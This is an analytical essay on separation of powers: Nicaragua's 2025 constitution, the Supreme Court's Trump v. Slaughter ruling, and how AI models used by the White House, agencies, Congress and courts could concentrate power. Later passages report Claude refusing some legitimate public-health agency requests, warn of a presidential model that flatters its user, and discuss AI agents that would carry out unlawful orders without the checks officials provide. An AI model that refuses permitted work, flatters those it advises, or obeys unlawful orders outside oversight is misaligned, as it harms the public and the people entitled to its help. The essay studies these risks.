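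The term "façade constitution" comes from the political scientist Giovanni Sartori. I-CONnect's *Constitutional Text and Political Reality in China* describes how a Chinese scholar, Professor Zhang, applied it to China's constitution, which lists many ideals but has no effective means of enforcing them. Zhang thought the document useful only for the government's image. Sartori distinguished façade constitutions from nominal ones, which openly describe unlimited power. In 2025, Nicaragua's constitution moved from façade towards nominal in how it describes relations between the branches.

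The legal scholars David Law and Mila Versteeg call a constitution a sham when the government does not keep the constitution's promises, and they have tried to measure the gap. According to I-CONnect's *Uganda at 50 and the Problem of Sham Constitutions*, they look at three groups of rights: personal integrity (protection from abuses such as torture); political and civil liberties; and social, economic and group rights. A country scores lowest when its constitution promises many rights and its government upholds few. If two governments both torture prisoners and ban opposition parties, but only one has a constitution that forbids these things, that one scores worse. In Law and Versteeg's ranking, Sudan came last and Zimbabwe next to last, while Uganda, despite a grim record on personal integrity, was not among the worst 25.

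The measure covers rights, not the arrangement of branches, but the same logic applies to article 129. When Ortega deleted the promise of independent powers, he narrowed the gap between text and practice without making any judge freer. The gap on rights remains wide. The 2025 text forbids arbitrary detention, yet an exile association counts at least 72 imprisoned opponents and critics, 33 of them in conditions of forced disappearance, according to Infobae. Unkept promises may also do harm. In *The Problem of Constitutional Rights Inflation*, Chilton and Versteeg (2025) argue that a longer list of rights gives governments excuses to ignore the ones they dislike, and test this with a survey experiment in Chile and data from 1946 to 2018.

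The V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg rates what governments do, regardless of what they promise. Its index of judicial constraints on the executive runs from 0 to 1 and combines experts' ratings of whether the government respects the constitution, whether it obeys the courts and how independent the judges are. A second index covers the legislature, including whether it investigates the executive and whether opposition parties can exercise oversight. Because the ratings concern conduct, Nicaragua's 2025 reform should have changed them very little if it only formalized existing practice.

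Such scores do not show why a court gives way. Magistrates may issue the same rulings out of fear, loyalty or honest agreement, and each motive calls for a different remedy. V-Dem also asks experts whether the government obeys rulings it dislikes, and where a court never issues any, they have to imagine what would happen. *Sham Constitutions*, Law and Versteeg's article, has a different weakness, since a country can improve its score by promising less. *Empirical research in comparative constitutional law*, a review of quantitative work in the field, describes such work as useful at present mainly for starting debates about assumptions. That seems fair here, because the scores can show that Nicaragua's branches stopped resisting Ortega, and roughly when, but only the history shows how he managed it.

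### Why keep the branches, and why stop claiming independence

Even an absolute ruler needs someone to try thefts and register votes. That explains why there were separate offices, but not why Ortega kept calling them independent. The 2009 ruling suggests a reason, because a separate Court gave him a second way to get what he wanted, with a legal reason attached, after the Assembly had refused him the votes he needed. The title of Pérez-Baltodano's study of that year describes this as a consolidation of rule by law and a weakening of the rule of law (Pérez-Baltodano (2010), in *Nicaragua*).

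The legal reason also had financial value because the government relied on foreign donors. The Tico Times reported in 2009 that allegations of fraud in municipal elections had just cost Nicaragua more than $150 million in international aid, so the government had cause to look lawful. But a friendly ruling impresses outsiders only if they believe the court might have ruled the other way. Few can have believed that after the arrests of 2021, and Nicaragua left the Organization of American States in 2023, so by 2025 Ortega gained very little from claiming that the court was independent.

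Ortega's supporters explain the reform differently. López (2025), a Sandinista legislator, says it writes the "People as President" model into the constitution, a direct democracy in which the people rule through the presidency. If the people hold all power and cannot oppress themselves, they need no independent branches to protect them. But the theory requires some way for the people to show that the presidency no longer represents them, and Ortega has since announced an end to elections.

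Edwin Castro, who led the Sandinista deputies, told the Assembly that the reform set down "our current reality", according to El Comercio. Opponents agreed that it described what already existed. A critic quoted in The Tico Times' *How Nicaragua's Constitutional Reform Intensifies Political Control* (2024) thought the only new element was that the dictatorship would now be in the constitution. Neither statement explains why the existing arrangement was written down.

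The opposition explains the change as preparation for succession. Ortega was 80 when the deputies voted in October 2026. In Último Segundo's *Parlamento da Nicarágua aprova fim do cargo de vice-presidente* (2026), Félix Maradiaga, an opposition leader whom the government jailed and then expelled in 2023, called the vote the regime's third change of course in under three years. He argued that a dictatorship in control would not need to rewrite its constitution every few months, and that the couple want to pass power to their son Laureano.

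Maradiaga is not a neutral witness, and succession alone cannot explain the 2025 reform, because Murillo, as vice-president, would already have taken over if Ortega had died. Co-presidency does give her full authority while he is alive but in failing health. The coordination clause also gives whoever holds the office a written claim to the obedience that magistrates and deputies had owed to Ortega through decades in his party. That claim may not help Murillo much, because she would be asking officials to obey a constitution they have ignored for years while following Ortega.

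## The Federal Trade Commission and the unitary executive

Ortega controlled Nicaragua's magistrates and deputies largely through his power over whether they kept their posts. American presidents have no such power over federal judges or members of Congress. But for a century American lawyers argued about whether Congress could protect officials inside the executive branch from dismissal by the president. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court decided most of that argument in the president's favour, in a case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which Congress created in 1914 to prevent unfair competition.

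### One agency, three kinds of work

The FTC makes rules, enforces them and judges disputes under them. Congress left it to decide which business practices are "unfair or deceptive", and its rules have the force of law. For example, its rules set out how websites must get a parent's consent before collecting a child's personal information, and in 2024 it tried to ban nearly all contracts that stop employees from moving to a competitor. Its staff investigate firms. It can charge a firm in its own proceedings, decide the case and order the firm to comply, with penalties if it doesn't, before the dispute reaches a court. It can also sue, and one of its suits led to a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon in September 2025. According to the majority opinion in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the agency administers about 80 statutes, which touch almost every part of the economy.

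New York City assigns writing its restaurant code, inspecting restaurants and holding hearings to three different bodies. At the FTC, the same commissioners are in charge of all three tasks, so those who wrote a rule may also accuse a firm of breaking it and then judge the case.

### Checks inside the executive

Congress tried to make this combination tolerable by dividing control of the agency. Five commissioners run it, serving staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three may be from the same party. The president nominates them and the Senate confirms them, but under the statute the president could dismiss one only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". These are forms of internal separation, meaning checks placed inside the executive. Another form is keeping the staff who prosecute a case separate from the staff who decide it.

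The law professor Neal Katyal made the general case for such checks in *Internal Separation of Powers* (2006). Because Congress often fails to restrain presidents, he wanted parts of the executive to restrain one another, through departments with overlapping duties, agencies that review other agencies' plans, and civil servants whose jobs do not depend on who is president.

Critics reply that protecting officials from the president does not make them neutral. Chief Justice John Roberts, who wrote the majority opinion in *Slaughter*, argued that without the president's supervision, independent agencies fall under the influence of Congress. He cited a 2001 article in which Elena Kagan, who later became a justice and dissented in *Slaughter*, made a similar point. The career of William Humphrey, an early commissioner, supports the critics. He was a former congressman with close ties to lumber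 companies that the FTC had investigated, and he owed his post more to party loyalty than to expertise.

But commissioners can check each other without being neutral. The cap of three commissioners from one party seems to rely on the other two being partisans, with a motive to object when the majority abuses its power. Madison expected ambition to make the branches of government check each other, and the cap applies the same idea within a single agency. This works only if the minority commissioners can object without losing their jobs.

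### From *Humphrey's Executor* to *Trump v. Slaughter*

The Constitution describes how the president appoints senior officials but mentions no way of removing them except impeachment. The First Congress debated the question in 1789 when it created a secretary of foreign affairs. Some members thought the Senate had to consent to a dismissal, and others thought Congress could decide the matter by statute. Madison argued that the power to dismiss was part of the executive power and so already belonged to the president. The House deleted a clause that seemed to give the president this power and substituted wording that assumed he had it. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court relied on the First Congress's decision when it held that President Wilson could dismiss the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without the Senate's consent, although a statute required it.

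The Court limited *Myers* in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed Humphrey, who was hostile to the New Deal, without giving a cause. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. The Court ruled unanimously for the estate. It reasoned that the FTC helped Congress by investigating and reporting, and helped the courts by recommending remedies in antitrust cases. Because this work was "predominantly quasi-judicial and quasi-legislative", the Court concluded that the commissioners exercised no part of the executive power and the president had no claim to control them.

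Few lawyers found this description convincing. In 1952 Justice Robert Jackson called "quasi" "a smooth cover which we draw over our confusion". In 1988 the Court upheld job protection for a special prosecutor but admitted that the FTC's powers would now count as executive, at least to some degree. In 2020 it struck down job protection for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. *Humphrey's Executor* still covered bodies like the FTC, but the Court had by then abandoned the decision's reasoning.

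In March 2025 President Donald Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He alleged no neglect or misconduct, but told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which considered themselves bound by the 1935 decision. The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three and overruled that decision.

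Roberts's argument begins with Article II, which vests "the executive Power" in one president. One person cannot execute every law, so he needs subordinates, and the power they use is his. If he could not dismiss them, they could use his power against his wishes. He must therefore be free to dismiss them at will, for any reason or none. This is the theory of the unitary executive, which holds that the president must control everyone who exercises executive power. Roberts then classified all of the FTC's rules, in-house judgments and lawsuits as executive.

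He defended the arrangement by arguing that voters know whom to blame when one person is responsible, whereas a committee can hide its faults. Hamilton had made this argument in Federalist 70, and Centinel had used much the same reasoning to oppose the Constitution.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Kagan and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, replied that the Constitution's silence left the question to Congress and the president, who had been creating such agencies together since 1887. She argued that the Constitution values continuity and impartiality as well as accountability, and quoted Madison's 1789 remark that an officer with partly judicial duties perhaps should not serve at the president's pleasure. Roberts answered that Madison had proposed a fixed term during which the president could still dismiss the officer.

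She also pressed the majority on the limits of its rule. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the dissenters asked why the judges of the Tax Court, who are not part of the ordinary judiciary, should keep their protection from removal if judging inside the executive is executive work. They asked the same about civil servants. Roberts replied that if Congress could protect any official whenever it seemed reasonable, it could take control of the Environmental Protection Agency and most of the Justice Department away from the president.

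Neither side drew a firm line. The majority's argument about the nature of the agency is strong, because the FTC in 2026 plainly exercises executive power. Its argument that the president's power to supervise commissioners must include the power to dismiss them at will is weaker. The old statute already let a president dismiss a commissioner who neglected her duty or abused her office. The ruling also lets him dismiss one who does her job lawfully but disagrees with him. The two sides mainly disagree about whether he needs that power to be responsible for executing the laws, and the phrase "the executive Power" does not settle the question.

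### What the dismissals did to the other checks

Sotomayor argued that protected tenure had supported the FTC's other safeguards. Without it, a president can get around the party limit by dismissing every commissioner from the other party, cut short a seven-year term at any time, and dismiss enough commissioners to leave only the chair. When the Court ruled, the FTC had two commissioners, both Republicans.

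She also pointed out that presidents had always had influence over the agency. They chose its chair and shaped its budget, and its priorities changed from one administration to the next. This supports her argument that the old arrangement left the president able to govern, but it also suggests that protected tenure had done less to keep politics out than its defenders claimed.

Congress can still create checks that do not depend on protecting commissioners from dismissal. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court has never questioned general procedural rules, such as those in the Administrative Procedure Act, for how agencies make rules and decide cases. Rules separating prosecuting staff from deciding staff could therefore survive, though the president could now dismiss the commissioners in charge of both. Congress could also require a quorum, or a majority so large that the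 president's party needs a vote from the other party. If the president then dismissed the other party's commissioners, the agency could not act, which would hinder a president who wanted new rules but help one who wanted fewer prosecutions.

### Gorsuch and the bargain Congress made

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with Roberts and wrote separately about the consequences. Before 1935, Congress risked strengthening the president whenever it gave an agency the power to make rules or judge cases, because the president could replace the agency's heads. *Humphrey's Executor* reduced that risk, and Congress went on to give such powers to one independent agency after another. Those agencies have now lost their protection from the president but kept their powers. They can still judge disputes in-house, Gorsuch wrote, but under the control of the White House.

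He worried most about combinations of these powers. A firm that had offended the White House might fend off the communications regulator, then face an FTC rule against one of its long-standing practices, and then a prosecution for an offence the securities regulator had just defined. Congress granted the powers by simple majorities but cannot easily take them back, because a president would probably veto the bill and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house.

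Gorsuch thought Congress might have given away as much power without the promise of independence, since it also gave broad powers to departments whose heads presidents could always dismiss. The evidence that independence mattered to Congress is stronger for particular agencies. Within weeks of the 1935 decision, the House amended the bill creating the National Labor Relations Board to include the same protection from dismissal, expressly because of the ruling. A 1941 study of the independent commissions found that nobody had proposed a trade commission that was not independent. Roberts replied that Congress had no legitimate interest in keeping a power it should never have taken from the president.

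Gorsuch's remedy is to return law-making to Congress and the judging of private rights to independent courts and juries. He thinks the Court already has the doctrines for this, including the rule that Congress may not delegate its legislative power. He concedes that judges have often declined to apply it because they doubted that Congress could write all the rules a complex society needs. That doubt remains, but there is now also the worry that a single official will write those rules.

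### The Federal Reserve, and officials lower down

On the same day, the Court kept job protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. Trump had announced in August 2025 that he was dismissing Lisa Cook, one of the seven governors, over alleged mortgage fraud before she took office. Her fourteen-year term runs until 2038, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026). In *Trump v. Cook*, five justices held that Trump had to give her notice of the charge and a chance to answer it. Roberts wrote this opinion too, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh was the only other member of the *Slaughter* majority to join it.

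The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) reads the decision as upholding the governors' protection from removal under the Constitution. The exception rests on the history of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816 and which influenced the money supply without being under the president's full control. Roberts described the Federal Reserve as part of that tradition and wrote that the government's position would turn protected posts into at-will ones. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented on the ground that Article II lets the president dismiss any executive officer (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*).

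Thomas's position follows more easily from the reasoning in *Slaughter*. The Federal Reserve also supervises banks and writes rules for them, which looks like executing the law. Lawyers at Jones Day think the Court has left open how much of this work can be done by officials whom the president cannot dismiss at will. Kavanaugh gave a version of the practical argument that markets would panic if a president could set interest rates by threatening to dismiss governors. But if good results can justify an exception for monetary policy, defenders of other agencies will ask why they cannot justify one for nuclear safety.

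*Slaughter* also left open whether Congress can still protect officials below the top from removal. Older decisions let Congress protect some inferior officers, who work under a superior whom the president appoints. Agency judges and ordinary civil servants have similar protections, which the Congressional Research Service thinks the reasoning in *Slaughter* may undermine. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told the ABA Journal that the majority's language was extraordinarily broad and made no exception for civil servants, although other precedents protect them. Presidents can also weaken civil service protections without a court ruling, because the law does not protect people in policy-making positions. Gorsuch noted that a 2026 regulation had moved tens of thousands more posts into that category.

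### Which separation?

Both sides claimed to be defending the separation of powers, but they had different ideals in mind. Roberts wrote that protected tenure violated the separation of powers, and Sotomayor wrote that his ruling "upends" it.

Roberts was defending the boundary between branches. In his view, Congress may not take away part of the president's power, much as Vile's pure doctrine forbids one branch to encroach on another. But he maintained that boundary by treating everything an agency does as executive, including making rules and judging cases. This classifies acts by who performs them instead of by what they are, so all three functions can end up under one person without breaching separation as he understands it.

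Sotomayor was defending checks and what Waldron calls the division of power. She could accept an agency that makes rules, prosecutes and judges, provided that no single person controls it completely. Gorsuch asked for the separation of functions, and he would have objected to the FTC's combination of functions even when its commissioners were protected from removal.

The separation of persons came up mainly in an argument about the Sinking Fund Commission of 1790, which managed public debt and had the chief justice and the vice-president among its members. Sotomayor cited it as an early body that the president could not fully control. Roberts answered that the president could have removed both men from the commission without touching their other posts. After *Slaughter*, the FTC's commissioners are still different people from the president, with their own opinions and liability. But they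 have lost secure tenure, one of the four marks of a distinct office-holder, and the history of the Ming censors suggests how much the other three depend on it.

### A model of the president at every desk

A president who has the legal right to dismiss the heads of agencies may still not know what their staff are doing. In a lecture eight months before *Slaughter*, Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota and a former Justice Department lawyer, argued that this practical difficulty has restrained presidents more than the Constitution has (Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*). Nearly three million people work in the executive branch, and they can delay an order, read it narrowly or never hear what the president wants. Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, a general used to being obeyed, would give orders from the Oval Office and find that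 nothing happened.

Rozenshtein expects AI to remove the difficulty. Developers could train a model, which he calls "TrumpGPT", on a president's speeches, orders and social media posts until it predicted his preferences. Agencies could run every memo and draft rule past it, and it could supply a presidential opinion even on subjects the president had never thought about, such as wetlands permits or organic labels. Staff would occasionally show him a few of its decisions and correct the model where he disagreed. Monitoring could use the same technology. In 2025 the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort federal employees' replies to an email that pressed them to accept new conditions or resign.

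Having a model decide as it predicts the president would decide would carry out the unitary executive theory more completely than the power to dismiss officials could, and it would also expose a gap in the theory. If the model makes a million decisions a year and misjudges the president in one case out of a hundred, he would have rejected ten thousand of its decisions. A review of a random hundred should turn up only about one of them. Roberts's argument depends on the president being answerable for what his subordinates do, but here voters would be blaming him for a machine's guesses about his views. An ordinary official also guesses at his views, but she can ask, and a superior can question her about her answer.

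Rozenshtein describes other uses of AI that would also enlarge presidential power, such as automated surveillance and mass persuasion. One of these uses, detecting every violation of the law, raises another form of Gorsuch's problem. Congress has set harsh penalties on the assumption that prosecutors will ignore trivial violations. If AI detects every violation and the president orders action on all of them, those statutes become much harsher without a vote in Congress.

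Rozenshtein concludes that friction in the bureaucracy may be worth keeping. His argument is strongest when an order is unlawful. When officials are slow to carry out a lawful order because they dislike it, they frustrate the people who voted for the policy. Defenders of internal separation have to accept this drawback or find checks that target unlawful orders more selectively.

### One model in the Oval Office

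DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, accepts in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* that AI could concentrate power. Unlike Rozenshtein, he expects the larger change to come from sending information up to a single model that advises the president. He imagines a central interface connected to specialised AI agents, each drawing on secret and public data. The agents might mirror the cabinet, with one for defence and one for the Treasury, or divide the work by task, with one for legal analysis and one for finding flaws in a plan. Keeping their data separate would stop one agent's invented fact from reaching the others.

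Like the Ming censors, a presidential model could bring a ruler reports that had not passed through his ministers. Advisers would lose some of the influence they get from deciding what reaches a president and in what order. They might also lose the chance to tell him he is wrong. DiNapoli warns that a model that tends to flatter its user could become an echo chamber at the top of government.

DiNapoli finds few legal limits on a president's use of AI. Most restrictions on the government's use of AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which do not bind the president. The Fourth Amendment would still restrict surveillance, and the law on presidential records might require the White House to keep the model's outputs. Delegation is a harder question. Justice Department lawyers have long held that only the president can decide whether to sign a bill, but it is unclear whether a president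 who always follows a model's advice is making the decision. He cites a company survey in which 44 per cent of senior executives said they would override a planned decision because of AI advice.

For internal separation, the threat Rozenshtein describes seems larger than the upward flow, because even a well-informed president needs people to carry out his orders, and Rozenshtein's system changes what happens at the point where those people can refuse. DiNapoli does not show that the upward flow matters more. The two systems would also strengthen each other, since a president could use one to learn of resistance and the other to get around it.

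### Machines that obey the law

*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) goes further and considers AI agents that replace officials. A civil servant who receives an unlawful order has several reasons to refuse. The law protects her job if she refuses, a later administration may prosecute her if she obeys, and she has convictions of her own. An AI agent has none of these reasons unless someone supplies a substitute, and O'Keefe et al. expect developers to build such agents to obey. The agents would not leak to the press either, unlike the people who exposed the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib, and they could act before a court had time to intervene.

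The three lawyers offer a research agenda rather than a finished programme. They ask how inspectors general could learn enough about the executive's AI while remaining independent of a president whose control the Supreme Court keeps extending. They also ask whether courts need better AI tools of their own to keep up, and how to tell when human delay protects liberty and when it serves no purpose.

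Their questions also raise the opposite possibility, that AI could make government more faithful to the law. Developers might build systems that comply automatically with court orders, answer subpoenas from Congress or report abuses to a committee. Such a system would have no career to protect and could treat identical cases identically, which human officials often fail to do. If it worked, a president might find it harder to carry out an unlawful order than now, when he can look for an official willing to obey.

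For that to happen, someone other than the president would need a say in what the system counts as law. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel now advises the executive on what the law requires, and O'Keefe and colleagues worry that biased opinions from it could approve harmful uses. A system trained to follow those opinions scrupulously would still do what the president wanted. Rozenshtein adds that nobody yet knows how to teach a model what following the law means, and that a president could veto any bill requiring it.

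If Congress did pass such a law, a president could use *Slaughter* to argue against it, because a machine that rejects his instructions resembles an officer he cannot dismiss. The better reply is probably that the statute, like procedural rules, would control how anyone may use the power without giving it to someone else. That reply works well for a duty to obey court orders, which already binds the president's human subordinates. It works less well for a duty to send Congress a live feed of the executive's work, and a Court that distrusts congressional influence over agencies might well strike that duty down.

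## One AI supplier for Congress, agencies and courts

Rozenshtein and DiNapoli expect a president to gain power from AI systems that he controls. Federal officials also use chatbots that a few private companies sell to everyone, and in August 2025 one of those companies offered the same product to Congress, the agencies and the courts at once. A shared supplier can give all three branches the same source of summaries, drafts and advice, even though it does not move power from one office to another.

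### What each branch uses

In 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the federal government, made a series of agreements with AI companies to supply their products almost free under a programme called OneGov. OpenAI's offer of ChatGPT covered only the executive branch, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Offers Claude to US Government Workers for $1*. On 12 August Anthropic announced that it would supply its chatbot, Claude, to all three branches for $1 per agency for up to a year. But GSA (2025) made the offer to Congress and the judiciary "pending their approval", and told them to buy through their own contracts.

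The introductory prices have mostly ended. OpenAI moved to charging by use in September 2026 (Will 2026, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). Anthropic followed on 27 October with a 40 per cent discount and no minimum purchase (Wilkinson 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Google was then still charging agencies $0.47 for Gemini, an offer due to end on 15 November.

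Congress makes its own rules on AI use. In March 2026 a memo from the Senate's chief information officer approved Gemini, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot for staff, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Claude models are no longer available*. The memo suggested using Copilot to summarise information, draft documents and prepare briefings. A House policy of September 2024 forbids staff from entering sensitive information into chatbots.

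The federal courts' administrative office issued interim guidance in July 2025 that allows courts to experiment with AI but warns them against delegating decisions to it. That October two judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee that an intern had used ChatGPT and a law clerk had used Perplexity to help draft orders that contained serious errors. Both judges had withdrawn their orders.

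| Branch | Known access or rule | Date | Not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive agencies | Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini through OneGov | From August 2025 | How far staff rely on the answers |
| Senate | Gemini, ChatGPT and Copilot approved | March 2026 | Why the list omits Claude |
| House | No sensitive information in chatbots | September 2024 | The detailed guidance |
| Federal courts | Experiments allowed, with a warning against delegating decisions | July 2025 | Which tools most judges' staff use |

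Neither GSA's announcement nor Anthropic's *Offering expanded Claude access across all three branches of the U.S. government* (2025) names a congressional office or a court that accepted the offer. A list of approved products may not show which models people are using. Goodwin and Salem's *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government 'for the People'?* (2026) notes that Claude also runs inside other companies' products, including Copilot, which the Senate approved. The version of Copilot that Senate staff have may or may not use Claude.

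### One regulation, three readers

Officials in each branch have used chatbots to summarise or draft documents, so one model could end up helping at every stage of a regulation. Suppose the Labor Department wants employers to give outdoor workers a paid break every two hours on hot days, and 30,000 people send in comments. A department lawyer asks a model to sort the comments and draft replies. A few roofing firms write that extra breaks mean extra trips up and down ladders, and that falls kill more roofers than heat does. The model files their letters under "cost to employers", and the department replies with an estimate of lost working time without addressing the risk of falls.

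Staff of the Senate committee that oversees the department then ask the same model what is controversial about the rule. It describes a trade-off between heat illness and cost. At the hearing, senators question the secretary about cost, and nobody mentions ladders. Congress could cancel the rule by passing a resolution, but nobody proposes one.

Finally the roofers sue. An agency must answer significant comments, and a court can set a rule aside if the agency fails to. A law clerk uses the model to check whether the department answered the roofers' comments, and gets the answer that it did, with a cost estimate.

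The court is better protected than the committee, because the roofers' lawyer will quote the letters about ladders in her brief and the judge can read them. Nobody in the Senate hearing had a similar reason to go back to the letters. In court, the mistake will survive only if the judge trusts the summary over the brief, or if the lawyer relied on the same model and never raised the point.

The model's reading had some basis, since longer jobs do cost employers money. A department lawyer, a committee aide and a law clerk could each read that summary and see nothing wrong. A second run might correct a chance mistake, but if the model misfiled the letters because of something it learned in training, all three offices are likely to repeat the mistake.

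### How suppliers differ in reading policy

Some evidence suggests that a model's interpretation of a policy depends on its supplier. For *When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations* (Tech Policy Press), Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) gave several commercial models the same prompts and scoring checklist, developed with expert advice. The models judged how far each policy concerned national security, safety and security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and economic resilience. The study began with 91 policies and then tested the results on 883 more documents about governing AI.

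xAI's Grok tended to reduce a policy to one subject. In more than a third of cases, it gave a single dimension over 80 per cent of the total weight. ChatGPT and Claude were more than twice as likely to identify several goals in a policy. The Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi behaved more like Grok, often giving a zero to any dimension they treated as irrelevant. The pattern held in both sets of documents, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

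One of the documents was a Biden administration rule on which countries could buy advanced American AI technology. When asked only what the rule was about, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all gave national security as the answer. When given the checklist, ChatGPT and Claude also identified the rule's cybersecurity safeguards, compliance requirements and audits, while Grok still described it mainly as an export control.

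Carvão and colleagues do not claim to know why the models differ, but they list training data, product design and hidden instructions among the possible causes. The article does not report how often trained analysts agreed with each model. Some laws have one main purpose, so a narrow reading is not always a mistake. Still, the test shows that an agency may notice different things in a text if it changes supplier.

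The test is weaker evidence that branches with the same supplier will notice the same things, because it gave every model identical prompts. A committee and an agency would ask different questions, which can bring out different parts of a document. But Grok's tendency persisted even though the test used a detailed checklist, so careful prompting may not remove a habit that affects how a model reads every document.

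### The Defense Department and Anthropic

In 2026 the executive tried to exclude one of these suppliers, Anthropic, from government work. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, had used versions of Claude built for national security since March 2025. Anthropic's terms allowed the department to use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits were only contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the department used the model.

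In autumn 2025 the department demanded a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. He threatened to declare it a supply-chain risk if it refused, a label meant for suppliers who might compromise military systems, or to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

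Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out (PBS, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

The order disrupted agencies that had no part in the dispute. The health department, which had given Claude to all its staff in December, disabled it, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*. The Treasury moved about 100 software engineers to other products, and a spokesman said the change had been easy, according to FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*. The State Department could replace Claude quickly because it had built its internal chatbot to run on several models. However,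 the OpenAI model it switched to had no information from after May 2024.

### Did the dispute reach Congress and the courts?

Trump's order was addressed to agencies, but ending the OneGov deal also affected the other branches. A GSA official told Reuters that this ended Anthropic's availability to the "Executive, Legislative, and Judicial branches through GSA's pre-negotiated contracts" (report carried by Republic World, 2026). Congress and the courts could still have bought Claude on their own terms, but they lost the $1 price because of a dispute that involved neither of them. The Senate left Claude off its list less than two weeks after the order. Its reasons are not public, and factors other than the order, such as cost or security, may have contributed.

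Anthropic sued in California and in Washington because the government had used two different statutes against it. On 26 March the California court suspended the president's order, and GSA (2026) restored Anthropic to its purchasing lists. In August the same court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. The court rejected Anthropic's claim that the actions violated the separation of powers, but Anthropic won most of the rest of its case.

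In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second statute, two to one. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the national security version of Claude after delivery. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The majority also relied on Claude's past refusals of requests from another agency. The dissenting judge would have required evidence of malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

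The Defense Department can therefore still exclude Anthropic from its contracts, while civilian agencies can buy Claude at a discount. Wilkinson's account of the October agreement mentions only federal agencies, so it is unclear whether Congress and the courts can use the agreement. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

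### Four channels of influence

The dispute shows how a shared supplier could influence several branches at once. Some of this influence comes from the model's parameters, the numbers set in training that largely determine its answers. Offices that use the same model share them even when their data and conversations are separate. The appeals court accepted that training alone could interfere with the Defense Department's work. If so, training could also affect a Senate committee or a judge's chambers, which are much less able to test a model before they rely on it.

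Updates could affect several branches on the same day. Anthropic promised continuous updates in its 2025 offer, and Carvão and colleagues warn that a new model version may interpret policies differently from the old one. A committee that tested a model in March could be using a different version by June without deciding to change. Offices can guard against this by insisting on a fixed version, but they would wait longer for corrections.

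The supplier's usage rules can restrict what officials ask for. The rules for the Defense Department were only written terms, but the ordinary commercial version of Claude also has safeguards that can intervene in a conversation. In 2025 that version refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Committee staff investigating a biological weapons programme might get similar refusals. Goodwin and Salem think the public should worry that a company's resolve, rather than a law, kept the Pentagon from using Claude in autonomous weapons. Opponents of such weapons may be glad that Anthropic refused, but they can't vote the company out if it later refuses something they want.

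The executive also has influence over suppliers because it is by far the largest customer, and Congress and the courts together have a small fraction of its staff. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that Anthropic, in its case in Washington, presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. A company facing losses on that scale has a strong reason to build the model the executive wants.

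The executive has also tried to influence the output of AI models. In March 2026 GSA drafted a contract clause that would forbid suppliers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a system's output. The draft would also give the government an irrevocable licence to use AI systems for any lawful purpose, ExecutiveGov reports. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that technology companies were still objecting to a revised version in August, including to its "unbiased AI principles". Under a rule against bias, someone has to decide which answers are biased. If the executive decides, and the supplier changes the model it sells to everyone, a senator's staff will get answers shaped to satisfy the administration they are supposed to oversee.

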